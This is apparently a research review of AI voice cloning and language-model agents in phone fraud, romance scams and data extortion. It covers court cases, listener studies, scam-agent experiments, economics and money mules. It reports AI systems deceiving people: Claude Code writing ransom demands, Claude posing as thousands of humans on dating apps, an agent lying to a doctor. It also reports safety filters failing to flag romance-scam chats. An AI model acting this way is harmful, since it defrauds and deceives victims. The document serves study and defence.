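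In this case, a man gave orders for hours, while the supposed clone spoke for only seconds. Nobody has publicly identified him or whoever collected the money in Mexico. Arshad's account of the cloning rests on what Del Mastro told a television station, and police were still investigating. Del Mastro knows her daughter's voice far better than any outside expert, but she heard it over the phone, in terror and in tears.

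### Cloned officials

Reports disagree about who was extorted in a Mexican voice-cloning case announced in October 2026. According to the AFP story in Jamaica Observer, *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026), the suspects extorted judges, governors and presidential staff. Mexican reports based on the prosecutors' account describe those officials as the people the gang impersonated. Diario Amanecer's *Caen cinco por presunta red de extorsión que usaba IA* (2026) identifies the targets as politicians, public officials and business people.

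Police arrested a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, his wife, two of his children and a bodyguard. Prosecutors say the group used his old contacts to get phone numbers. Members first called targets, posing as senior officials' private secretaries, to win trust and gather information. They then called or sent messages as the officials, allegedly using AI to imitate their voices, and asked for money for political operations, or for jobs and contracts. The group could also invent a conversation between two officials and forward it to the target, who would seem to be overhearing them discuss the deal. In one attempt, the group allegedly offered a government contract to a company that makes technology for identity documents, for a large sum in cash.

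The former treasurer preferred cash because banks had flagged him over earlier offences. When he needed a bank transfer, the group allegedly used his daughter's architecture and construction company. The authorities date the scheme to at least 2021, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Cómo un exfuncionario estatal de Michoacán montó con IA una sofisticada red* (2026). Cheap cloning services spread only later, so the group probably didn't use cloned voices at first. A judge has ordered the five to stand trial for extortion. The group did use threats in some cases, but much of what prosecutors describe is closer to fraud. Investigators seized phones and matched some of them to numbers used to contact victims. Any forwarded voice messages that survive on those phones would be much stronger evidence than a press statement.

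A resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail in the voice of Steve Moser of the sheriff's office, as part of a scam about fake arrest warrants. The scammers also used Moser's picture. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) calls Moser the county sheriff, but it also quotes "Sheriff Chris Blackmon", and the local report it is based on describes the imitated officer as a captain. Blackmon said the callers had cloned the voice. No analysis of the voicemail has appeared, and the reports mention no payment or arrest.

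Cole links the case to recent warrant and jury-duty scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania. Reports of those scams describe some callers as sounding like local officers but do not explicitly mention cloning. A caller would hardly need an exact copy of the sheriff's voice to fool a resident who has seldom heard it, and the human callers described earlier got people to obey without copying a voice.

### Cloned executives

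The biggest recent case is in New York, where federal prosecutors announced charges on 5 November 2026 against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. The three are presumed innocent, and all were arrested in Europe and are awaiting extradition, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026).

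According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), prosecutors say in a press release that three men and their accomplices imitated the voices or images of chief executives and of lawyers at major firms to trick employees into wiring money. Each man faces seven counts, including wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering. The release attributes the imitations to "super intelligence", without using the term "artificial intelligence" or naming a tool. It therefore shows little about what the software did, including whether it produced recordings or converted a live speaker's voice.

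CaraComp's *AI Voice Cloning Fraud* (2026), published by a company that sells face-recognition software, gives further details second-hand, from another website's account of the indictment. In that account, the "chief executive" gave an order, a "lawyer" followed with instructions to send money to accounts around the world, and the group then converted it into cryptocurrency. A British financial technology company lost $11.6 million and a hospital system in Missouri lost $4.8 million. The second voice would have made the first more believable, much as the fake colleagues did for Arup's employee. An indictment is still an accusation, though it carries more weight than a police announcement because a grand jury has approved it and prosecutors must prove it at trial.

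Cole mentions another case from February 2026, in which criminals cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner and a private bank transferred $108 million. The New York charges also involve impersonated lawyers and reportedly cover the period up to that month, so adding the two sums could count the same money twice.

### Cloned victims

In one British scheme, criminals copy the victim's own voice. A caller asks someone, often an older person, to take a "lifestyle survey" about their health, money and personal details. National Trading Standards, which investigates consumer fraud, found that criminals use the answers to clone the person's voice and set up direct debits, regular payments taken from a bank account. Ramsey's *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments* reports that these include payments to banks and other financial providers, but does not identify who eventually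 profits.

In this scheme, the victim only has to talk for a while and does not have to believe a story or approve a payment. The clone then presumably gives the spoken consent that a company would otherwise need from the customer. Wherever a company accepts a voice as proof of identity, the caller no longer needs the victim to act. The evidence is an official statement without published technical findings, but investigators may have the audio because companies often record calls in which customers agree to payments.

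### How strong the evidence is

None of the nine cases below has a published forensic finding, so the table orders them by other evidence, from criminal proceedings to a victim's belief.

| Case | What the cloned voice allegedly did | Who received the money | Evidence that AI was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executives, 2024–26 | Ordered transfers | Accounts worldwide, then cryptocurrency | Federal charges |
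| Mexico, 2026 | Posed as officials, staged conversations | The suspects, in cash or through a company | Prosecutors' account, phones seized |
| Greece, 2026 | Reassured doubtful victims | Collectors at the door | Police statement |
| Arup, 2024 | Posed as colleagues on video | Bank accounts | Police statement |
| Florida, 2026 | Left a voicemail about a warrant | No payment reported | Sheriff's statement, voicemail exists |
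| UK surveys | Agreed to direct debits | Not disclosed | Statement by a public agency |
| Energy company, 2019 | Ordered a transfer | Account in Hungary | Insurer's and victim's belief |
| California, 2026 | Cried for help | Unknown recipient in Mexico | Victim's belief |
| Arizona, 2023 | Cried for help | Nobody | Victim's belief, after an operator's remark |

The two kidnapping hoaxes rank lowest for evidence, although stories of this kind dominate public warnings about cloning. The caller leaves only a short cry on an unrecorded line and, at most, a wire transfer collected abroad. Company frauds give investigators more evidence because they involve larger sums, bank records and often several calls.

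### Whether listeners can tell

In a 2023 study, Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London played English or Mandarin speech clips to 529 people and asked which were synthetic. Listeners identified the fakes 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. The software used to make the fakes was already dated, and participants, unlike someone answering a scam call, knew that some clips were fake.

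Newer clones are harder to detect. In *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic* (2025), Nadine Lavan and colleagues played listeners 80 voices, half of them human and half synthetic. Some of the synthetic voices were clones of particular people, made with ordinary commercial software from a few minutes of speech. Listeners judged the clones to be human 58% of the time and the real human voices 62% of the time, so they could hardly tell the two apart. They judged synthetic voices that did not copy anyone in particular to be human only 41% of the time.

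A caller who claims to be a particular daughter or boss has to sound both human and like that person. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested whether voice clones could do both in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025). When listeners compared a real recording with a clone of the same speaker, they thought both were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified the synthetic ones about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

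These listeners mostly heard strangers, in calm conditions and with decent sound. A mother has decades of practice with her daughter's voice and might notice an unfamiliar phrase or rhythm. But she may hear only sobbing on a poor line, and fear leaves her little attention for details. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people become less guarded when a voice resembles one they know. If so, knowing a voice would make people easier to deceive as well as helping them detect a fake. None of the three experiments measured whether people would send money.

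The results also give reason to doubt victims who are sure they heard a clone. If listeners call real human voices synthetic more than a third of the time, a victim who learns that the story was false can just as easily mistake an accomplice's real voice for a cloned one.

### What the official totals count

Consumers reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for 2024. Frauds that began with a phone call made up a little under $1 billion of that. The typical victim of such a call lost $1,500, more than with most other contact methods. The FTC sorts these reports by contact method and type of fraud, and the totals do not show how many callers used AI.

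In 2025 the FBI logged 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, according to figures that CaraComp quotes. In 2024 it received about 860,000 complaints of all kinds, with losses of $16.6 billion. The AI-related complaints for 2025 equal less than 3% of the 2024 complaints and about 5% of the 2024 losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints in 2024.

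The "AI-related" label covers much more than cloned voices, including complaints about fake videos of celebrities promoting investments and chatbots on dating sites. The $893 million is therefore not an estimate of losses to voice cloning, or even to phone calls. Investment fraud tends to involve very large sums, which may explain the high average.

According to Arshad, a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, more than five times what the FTC recorded for the previous year. A survey reaches some of the many victims who never complain to an agency. Twelve per cent of the scams in the survey involved AI or a deepfake, though that share, too, depends on what the victims noticed or assumed.

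Victims' reports can lead to both overcounting and undercounting of voice clones. A woman like Del Mastro will probably report an AI scam, whether the crying came from software or from an accomplice. A pensioner whose voice was cloned during a survey call may report only a direct debit that he does not recognise. The FBI reportedly considers its own figure an undercount, which is plausible for AI-assisted crime as a whole, since victims cannot see that software wrote a message or translated a script. For voice clones in particular, there is no basis for saying whether the overcount or the undercount is larger.

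Europol warned in its 2025 assessment of organised crime that voice cloning and live video fakes were making fraud and extortion worse. Interpol described AI in its 2024 assessment of financial fraud as one of several tools behind more professional scams. Neither assessment gave a figure for frauds committed with cloned voices.

Even a correct count of cases would not show how much more money criminals took because of voice cloning. Statistics count the whole loss in an AI-related complaint as AI-related, including money the victim would have paid anyway. Measuring the difference would require comparing similar calls with and without a cloned voice, and police files almost never contain such a comparison.

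## Experiments since 2024 on language models as callers

Experiments can count the failed calls that are mostly missing from police files. Because researchers can't commit the crimes they study, each study below replaces part of the crime with something harmless. In one, a researcher plays the victim. In others, volunteers try to keep made-up secrets or only say what they would do. The resulting percentages measure different things, so they should not be ranked against each other.

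### Completing the fraud

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether a model could complete a phone scam. They connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can hold a spoken conversation, to a web browser and gave it instructions for five common scams. A researcher took the call and played a credulous victim, who handed over passwords and one-time codes. The team ran each scam five times and checked the outcome on the real website, for example by confirming that money had moved at Bank of America.

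| Scam | Successes in 5 runs | 95% interval | Browser actions | Call time | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail login theft | 3 | 23–88% | 5 | 112 s | $0.28 |
| Instagram login theft | 2 | 12–77% | 4 | 77 s | $0.19 |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | 2 | 12–77% | 16 | 122 s | $0.12 |
| Bank transfer | 1 | 4–62% | 26 | 183 s | $2.51 |
| Fake tax official, gift card | 1 | 4–62% | 13 | 86 s | $0.17 |

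The model succeeded in 9 of 25 runs (36%). The standard error is √(0.36 × 0.64 / 25), or 9.6 percentage points, so two standard errors either way gives a range of about 17% to 55%. The table uses Wilson's method, which suits small samples better and gives 20% to 55%. The intervals for single scams are too wide to show that stealing a Gmail login is easier than emptying a bank account, although that is plausible.

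The average fee per successful scam was under $0.75, excluding failed runs. If a failed bank transfer cost as much as the successful one, the total cost of that success was five times $2.51, or $12.55, which is still very little compared with most bank balances.

In many of the scams, most failures came from mishearing, such as getting a letter wrong in a username. The bank's website also caused problems. In the one successful transfer, the model failed five times at steps such as finding the recipient or filling in the amount, but it tried again each time and finished in about three minutes. The victim was set up to be patient, and nobody tested whether the model could persuade a doubtful person. *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) went further on the conversation, with an agent that adapts its scam script to a simulated listener's replies and a speech program that turns the script into a voice call.

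GPT-4o is now an old model, and later tests have mostly measured talking and clicking separately. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven commercial voice agents on legitimate work, answering calls to a fictional bank's card service. A hundred simulated customers each called every agent three times, making 3,300 calls. The agents handled 63% of the calls correctly, from 43% for the worst agent to 71% for the best. That is somewhat better than the scores on the customer-service tests described earlier, though the tasks differ.

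A fraudulent caller would have an easier job in one respect, because it would not have to follow a bank's procedures. Many of the bank agents' failures were breaches of those procedures. For instance, the agents had to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it, but when a customer insisted on skipping that step, they followed the rule in only 1 of 33 calls.

The same test shows a weakness in companies that answer their phones with software, where a fraudster can get useful information without deceiving a person. The agents withstood crude pressure well, and turned away a caller posing as a branch manager in all 33 calls. But when a caller repeatedly failed the identity check, they handled only 11 of 33 calls correctly. Often an agent refused the request but still revealed information that would help the caller pass the check next time.

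In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) let agents operate real phones and real Chinese apps. Five models attempted 50 forbidden tasks, including fraud, harassment and fake reviews, and completed 68.8% of them on average. In one fraud task, GPT-5.4 left false ticket offers under posts about a concert, then read a target's profile and posting history and sent that person a tailored scam message. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model that anyone can download, completed 78% of the tasks in 58 seconds each, while people took 78 seconds per task by hand.

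None of these studies involved a live voice call, so they did not measure how often a current model succeeds when it has to talk and use a website at once. The rate is very probably higher than 36%. Fang and colleagues used primitive browser tools and expected better ones to raise the rate.

### Getting people to comply

*Sounds Vishy* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion in live phone calls. The researchers recruited 240 people through a paid research website and asked them to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant received company information, some of it confidential, and took three calls from a voice agent built on GPT-4 Turbo. Two of the calls were legitimate, and in the other the agent tried to obtain the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's social security number or the secretary's password. Participants learned only afterwards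 that software had made the calls.

The researchers varied how much they warned people, with 60 participants at each level, 20 for each secret.

| Instructions to the secretary | Gave the executive's number | Gave the social security number | Gave the password | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 18 | 14 | 14 | 77% |
| Do not disclose confidential information | 17 | 10 | 8 | 58% |
| The same, with examples | 8 | 8 | 7 | 38% |
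| A video saying callers had targeted the company | 6 | 8 | 6 | 33% |

Overall, 52% of participants gave up the secret. General advice did almost nothing to protect the phone number, perhaps because passing on a number seems like part of a secretary's job. The examples then cut disclosure by more than half. Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 48 offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked the caller to send an email instead of refusing outright, and the agent hung up. Both responses resemble the checks by outsiders that ended many of the coercion cases.

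These rates probably overstate the danger in some ways, because the participants had agreed to act as helpful employees and lost nothing by revealing invented secrets. The rates for the warned groups may also understate it, because those participants heard about phone fraud minutes before the call, which few real victims do.

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) used a far larger sample but a weaker test of behaviour. The study randomly assigned 4,100 American adults to 37 versions of the experiment. Each person heard one recording or read one transcript, then said whether they would do what the caller asked. The recordings used six voice systems, with human voices for comparison. The five scenarios were a MasterCard call, a Gmail call, a request for a donation, a police call involving a grandmother, and a sister in distress.

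Across the AI calls, 16.5% of people said they would comply or were unsure, and the researchers counted both answers as compliance. The highest rate, 36.1%, was for the sister in distress, whose voice was cloned with ElevenLabs software.

That figure supports only a limited conclusion. The listeners heard somebody else's sister and imagined she was theirs, so recognition and panic played little part, as in the earlier listening tests. Someone receiving a real call might obey more readily for both reasons, or might hang up and ring the sister. A human voice asking for a donation reached 32.6%, so much of the effect seems to come from the story.

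The researchers' comparison of scenarios supports this. The odds of compliance (the number who complied divided by the number who did not) were 5.33 times as high for the sister call as for the MasterCard call. The sister call's 36.1% compliance rate corresponds to odds of 0.565, so the MasterCard odds were about 0.106, meaning roughly one person in ten complied. The donation and grandmother calls had about three times the MasterCard odds, and the Gmail call was no different from MasterCard. Appeals to sympathy worked much better than the account-security story that banks warn about most.

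Suspecting that a caller was a machine gave people little protection. Listeners labelled AI voices as AI 70.3% of the time, but they recognised human recordings as human only 24% to 46% of the time, so they were calling most voices artificial. How persuasive the caller seemed was the strongest predictor of compliance, whether or not the listener took the voice for a machine. People who used AI often were no better at spotting it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a smaller experiment in which people and AI voices delivered identical scam scripts, likewise concluded that the cues listeners trust no longer match what speech software can do.

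*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, studies romance-baiting, a weeks-long fraud in which a scammer befriends someone by text message and eventually steers them into a fake investment. Its experiment is the only one in this section that followed a deception for several days and compared a model directly with human operators.

Researchers asked volunteers from a university community to chat on WhatsApp with two new acquaintances for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One acquaintance was a trained member of the university and the other was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the volunteers believed that both were people. The agent had a life story, a daily plan and a memory of earlier chats, and it added delays and typing errors. On the seventh day, each acquaintance asked the volunteer to install a harmless app standing in for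 a fake investment platform.

The model persuaded 46% of volunteers and the humans 18%. Volunteers also reported more trust in the model (p = 0.007), mostly because they felt a closer emotional connection to it. They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and several described it as an unusually good listener. Once told that one partner had been a machine, nearly all correctly identified which one. Those who had wondered during the week whether a partner was an AI had mostly dismissed the idea.

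Only 22 people finished the study, so the percentages correspond to about ten installations for the model and four for the humans. Because every volunteer met both partners, the right test compares those who obeyed only the model with those who obeyed only the human. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the model, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would arise 18% of the time. The recommended apps also differed, and some people may have preferred the model's productivity tool to the humans' puzzle game.

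The human operators were also a weak basis for comparison. They had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas a scam compound's workers have months of practice and face punishment for failing. The finding on trust is firmer, but it provides little direct evidence about phone calls, where the agent could not have taken minutes to reply.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether the content filters that AI companies offer developers would detect such a conversation. They generated 250 week-long romance-baiting chats, 250 ordinary chats and 250 examples each of two other scams, and counted a conversation as detected if the filter flagged any message in it.

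| Conversations | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's moderation tool | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake tax demand | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shop overpayment scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers read the flagged romance-baiting messages and found that all of them were innocent, so the filters had detected none of these scams. One flagged message, for example, was affectionate teasing misclassified as harassment. The two filters that also missed the tax demand check for abuse, not fraud. Llama Guard's failure is harder to fix. The test chats covered only first contact and friendship, before anyone mentions money, so a filter that reads one message at a time would find nothing wrong. A fake bank call should be easier to catch because it contains both an accusation and a demand within a few minutes.

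### What automated calling would earn

Whether a gang has reason to replace its callers depends on profit as well as persuasiveness. Heiding and colleagues estimated that a human caller paid American wages loses the organiser $27 an hour. Three of the six voice systems also lost money in their estimates, while the other three, from Google, Sesame and ElevenLabs, earned between $1 and $3 an hour.

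Someone has to build the system first. The researchers allowed 260 hours of work, or five hours a week for a year, at an engineer's wage of $62 an hour:

260 × $62 = $16,120

The ElevenLabs system would have to call around the clock for 226 days to earn back this cost, Google's for 282 and Sesame's for 655. That works out to profits of about $2.97, $2.38 and $1.03 an hour.

Those payback periods apply to a single phone line. One piece of software can run many lines, and ten of them would recover the building cost in 23 to 66 days if each earned as much as the first. The estimate of the building cost may also be too high, because Fang's and Figueiredo's teams each needed only about 1,000 lines of code, and coding agents now write much of that sort of program. For a sizeable gang, whether the calls are profitable therefore depends on the hourly margin.

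The margin is the difference between two amounts:

profit per hour = calls per hour × success rate × money taken per victim − running cost per hour

A small change in takings or running costs can turn a profit into a loss. The table below starts from takings of $8 an hour and running costs of $5 an hour. These values are illustrative and are not the study's inputs, but they give about the same profit as the ElevenLabs system.

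| Case | Takings per hour | Cost per hour | Profit per hour | Days to recover $16,120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $8 | $5 | $3 | 224 |
| Success rate halves | $4 | $5 | −$1 | Never |
| Success rate doubles | $16 | $5 | $11 | 61 |
| Victims lose ten times as much | $80 | $5 | $75 | 9 |
| Money mules keep 40% | $4.80 | $5 | −$0.20 | Never |
| Human caller on $35 an hour | $8 | $35 | −$27 | No software to build |
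| Human caller on $2 an hour | $8 | $2 | $6 | No software to build |

Earning $8 an hour is very little for this kind of crime. The typical American who lost money to a phone fraud in 2024 lost $1,500, so $8 an hour amounts to one such victim about every 190 hours, or every 3,750 calls at 20 short calls an hour. If 16.5% of calls brought in $1,500 each, a single line would take nearly $5,000 an hour, and gangs would have automated long ago. A profit of a few dollars implies that real calls succeed far less often than the survey answers suggest, or bring in far less money. Many people never pick up, and many who say they might comply would not.

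The costs per success reported in the experiments are lower than a real scammer's would be. Figueiredo and colleagues reported $0.50 to $1.16, but their participants had signed up to answer the phone.

Heiding wrote in an online comment that a worker in the Philippines on $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, though he expects this to change within years. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 scam compound insiders between 2022 and 2025: 115 low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 managers, money launderers, AI specialists and other senior figures. Insiders named cost as the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked labour was cheaper than a model.

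The running costs in Meyer and colleagues' test suggest that this may already be out of date. Dividing each agent's cost per call by the length of its typical call gives about $0.70 to $7 per hour of talk, excluding phone charges. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live comes to roughly $0.80, well under $2, and a gang would pay for it only while it was talking. It would be more cost-effective than the Philippine caller if it persuaded as many people, but nobody has shown that it does.

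Heiding (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, estimates that automation makes phishing email up to 50 times as profitable and says that models already cost less than even scammers in low-income countries. An ignored email costs almost nothing, but a call keeps running up charges for as long as an unconvinced person stays on the line.

The insiders' accounts also show that the savings from automation would come mainly from making first contact and building trust, which was the work of 87% of the staff in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. The rest handled the final theft, laundering, technology and management. All 34 insiders who spoke about AI from late 2024 onwards used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies, and workers still pasted the text into the chat themselves. None reported a fully automated scam. Every group left the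 final request for money to its most skilled staff, because a mistake at that point would waste weeks of work.

Replacing the 87% would cut that division from 300 people to about 40. Those 40 would still have to close each fraud and move the money, so the replacement alone would not let them rob more victims.

### Callers or money mules as the bottleneck

In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued in the early 2010s that the bottleneck in online fraud is moving the money. They started from Regulation E, an American rule that entitles customers to a refund when a thief uses their bank password. A bank can reverse a transfer made with a stolen password, so a thief who sends the money straight to himself may lose it. He needs a mule, who receives the reversible transfer and sends the money on in a form that nobody can reverse,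 such as cash. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the mule bears the loss.

Stolen passwords are therefore worth little without mules. *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) concluded that a small fall in the number of compromised accounts would not reduce fraud, and that the only effective way to reduce it was to make mules harder to recruit. We Fight Fraud, a British consultancy, repeated this advice in its own study of mules.

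The same reasoning applies to automated callers. If a gang persuades 15 people a day but has mules for only ten transfers, it completes ten frauds. If it switches to a voice agent that persuades 30 people a day, it still completes only ten, because it cannot collect the other 20 victims' money. Automation can then save the gang wages, but the public loses no more money than before.

However, phone fraud fits the argument imperfectly. A victim who makes the payment herself has authorised it, so American law gives her much weaker grounds for a refund. The gang still needs an account to receive the money, but it has less need for someone to make the transfer irreversible. Gift cards and cryptocurrency reduce that need further. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years.

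Newer research partly supports the two Microsoft researchers. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews studies of spam and other cybercrime and finds the same imbalance. Criminals can multiply accounts, web traffic and infrastructure cheaply, while ways of cashing out are scarce, subject to identity checks and slow to expand. In the spam trade, a handful of banks processed most of the purchases. But spammers needed banks that would accept card payments for them, and such banks are much harder to replace than a student with a current account.

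The supply of mules seems able to grow. The trade publication AML Intelligence reported that mule cases rose by 168% in the first half of 2025, according to BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection to banks and used data from more than 200 American institutions. BioCatch also saw a threefold rise in bots used to open fraudulent accounts, and these bots could replace some human recruits. *Exposing the Underground Mule-as-a-Service Economy* (2026), by the security company KELA, describes an underground market in mule services. Both companies profit from alarm about mules, and detected cases can also rise because banks have become better at finding them.

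*Following the Fraud*, by the British security think tank RUSI, traced payments out of known mules' accounts at Lloyds Bank. Digital banks, payment firms and other newcomers received a disproportionate share of the money. Each new company of this kind may give criminals another place to send funds without having to win over an established bank.

Total fraud losses are also hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on how much money criminals can collect. The House Financial Services Committee's *Fighting Back* (2026) puts reported American losses at $15.9 billion for 2025, 28% more than the year before. Criminals must have found ways to collect the extra money, whether through mules, cryptocurrency or larger sums per transfer.

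The need for mules therefore raises the cost of fraud more than it limits its scale. A gang that persuades more victims can probably find more mules, but it has to pay for them, replace those whose accounts the banks close and accept more risk of arrest. If automated calling spreads and mules stay scarce, gangs will compete for them and the mules' share of the proceeds will rise. With the margins that Heiding and colleagues estimated, a modest rise would make the cheapest calls unprofitable again but would barely affect frauds that take a victim's life savings.

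## Automated callers and AI-assisted extortion in criminal hands since 2025

When Fang, Bowman and Kang published their experiment in October 2024, they knew of no widespread use of autonomous voice scams. Since then, security companies have reported that criminals rent and sell voice agents, and AI developers have described models that stole data and wrote extortion demands. The evidence for automated extortion is much stronger than the evidence for automated calls, because developers can read records of what their models did, while hardly anyone has published a recording of a criminal voice agent.

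### Voice agents and the ShinyHunters thefts

ShinyHunters is a criminal group that steals companies' customer data and threatens to publish or sell it unless they pay. *The Cost of a Call* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) explained how a series of such thefts began that year. A caller posing as IT support talked an employee into approving an app in Salesforce, a service where companies keep customer records. The approval let the thieves copy the records in bulk, which the caller could not have done without deceiving someone who had access. The company then received a demand for bitcoin by phone or email, sometimes months later, with a 72-hour deadline. Google itself lost business contact details to a similar attack.

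Büyükkaya (2025), an analyst at the security company EclecticIQ, attributed these thefts to ShinyHunters in *ShinyHunters Calling* and said that people linked to the group had used Bland and Vapi, two commercial platforms for automated phone calls. According to Büyükkaya, the AI agents changed their story in response to what the victim said, and the criminals could choose the voice's gender and accent.

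But he also quotes the group's leader, who calls himself ShinyCorp, as crediting all the voice phishing to members of Scattered Spider, a loose network of hackers known for deceiving company help desks. ShinyCorp may have been boasting about them, and they could have used voice agents. But ShinyCorp's recruiting supports his account, because he looked for people who had already deceived others by phone, including some who had posed as support staff for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. He would have had less reason to do so if software could make the calls equally well.

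Büyükkaya does not say how many AI calls were made or identify any company that a voice agent deceived. His screenshots of Bland show features that any customer can use. Google's account of the same campaign, last updated in August 2025, describes human operators and does not mention voice agents, although an employee who was fooled might not have known whether the caller was human. People probably made most of the calls that led to the big thefts. Voice agents could have made anything from a few trial calls to a large number of first contacts.

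Some automated calls involve no language model. Büyükkaya describes "press-one" services, in which a machine-generated voice asks the victim to press 1, and a fixed template then collects the login details. A victim could easily report such a call as an AI scam.

### ATHR, a criminal service with a voice agent

ATHR is a criminal service that costs $4,000 plus 10% of the customer's profits. *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (April 2026), published by the email security company Abnormal AI, describes how it works. The customer sends fake security alerts that contain a phone number but no link. When a recipient calls the number, ATHR passes the call to a human operator or a voice agent. The voice agent follows a ten-part script about suspicious activity on the recipient's account and ends by asking for a six-digit code.

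During the call, the victim can have a fake login page open for one of eight brands, including Google, Microsoft and Coinbase, and the operator can switch the page as the conversation progresses. Victims type their passwords there, so the agent does not have to hear the passwords correctly. Mishearing was one of the main causes of failure in Fang's experiment.

Getting victims to ring in also makes the calls cheaper, because people who ring already half believe the alert, so the agent wastes less time on those who would never comply. If each victim lost $1,500, the typical loss in an American phone fraud, the customer would keep about $1,350 after the seller's share. Three victims would then cover the $4,000, not counting phone lines and money mules.

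The evidence that ATHR does all this is uneven.

| Claim | Evidence that Abnormal AI gives |
|---|---|
| A voice agent asks callers for a code | A screenshot with seven of the script's ten sections |
| Criminals are using the service | A dashboard showing 243 interactions and 12 active sessions |
| It captures passwords | A screenshot of email addresses and passwords with times |
| One person can run several campaigns without trained callers | None beyond the product's features |

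Abnormal AI does not explain how it obtained the screenshots, and a seller can fill a dashboard with test data. Even if the 243 interactions are genuine, the figure does not separate calls that the voice agent handled from those that people handled. The company published no recording, victims' names or losses. Help Net Security's *AI platform ATHR makes voice phishing a one-person job* repeated the company's account without adding any of this evidence.

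ATHR includes a full workspace for human callers, with a queue of incoming calls and space for notes, so the seller evidently expects some customers to keep using people. Abnormal AI describes what ATHR does only up to the point where it has the login details, so the customer presumably still has to enter the account, move the money and find somewhere to send it.

Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that a study co-written by the criminologist Benoît Dupont found forum advertisements for AI systems that make fraudulent calls and deal with the victims. The same forums contained complaints about quality and services that soon disappeared. The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but the products may not work.

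### What models did in extortion and fraud

AI developers see their users' instructions and their models' replies, so they can describe more fully than outsiders which tasks people did and which the software did. But they publish their most striking cases, and they cannot see what a criminal does with another company's product.

The first detailed case of extortion appeared in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and copied data. It then analysed the victims' finances to set the ransoms, wrote notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, occasionally more, usually within 48 to 72 hours,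 and drew up alternative plans, such as selling the data or extorting the individuals named in it.

The criminal set the aim, supplied preferred methods and told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. Within those instructions, Claude chose how to enter networks and which data to take. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

Extortion over stolen data suits a language model much better than a fake bank call does. The model can steal the data without persuading anyone and then threaten the victim in writing, which avoids mishearing and awkward pauses. A criminal who takes the ransom in bitcoin also doesn't need a money mule's bank account.

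A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described several groups of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who worked in a similar way. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operation copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, the thieves took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. In the report's hacking cases, people generally chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken.

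Anthropic lists voice phishing among the affiliates' ways of getting in but does not say whether people or software made the calls. Most of the intrusions began with stolen login details. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left there. A gang that finds a working key this way does not need to phone an employee, so automation may replace some phone deception even if it never produces a convincing caller.

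Automated conversation has gone furthest in text. In 2025 Anthropic found a Telegram bot, with over 10,000 monthly users, that wrote replies for romance scammers to send. In April 2026 it found a Chinese company running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude held the conversations. Over two weeks, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people in chats with at least 25,000 users, although the company promised that everyone on the apps was human. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per user.

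The company also recruited about one real person for every three AI personas. These recruits did what Claude could not, such as appearing on live video calls and following users on social media, which reassured anyone who had become suspicious. When they chatted with users, another AI model offered them three replies to choose from. The company paid them for each message, call and follow.

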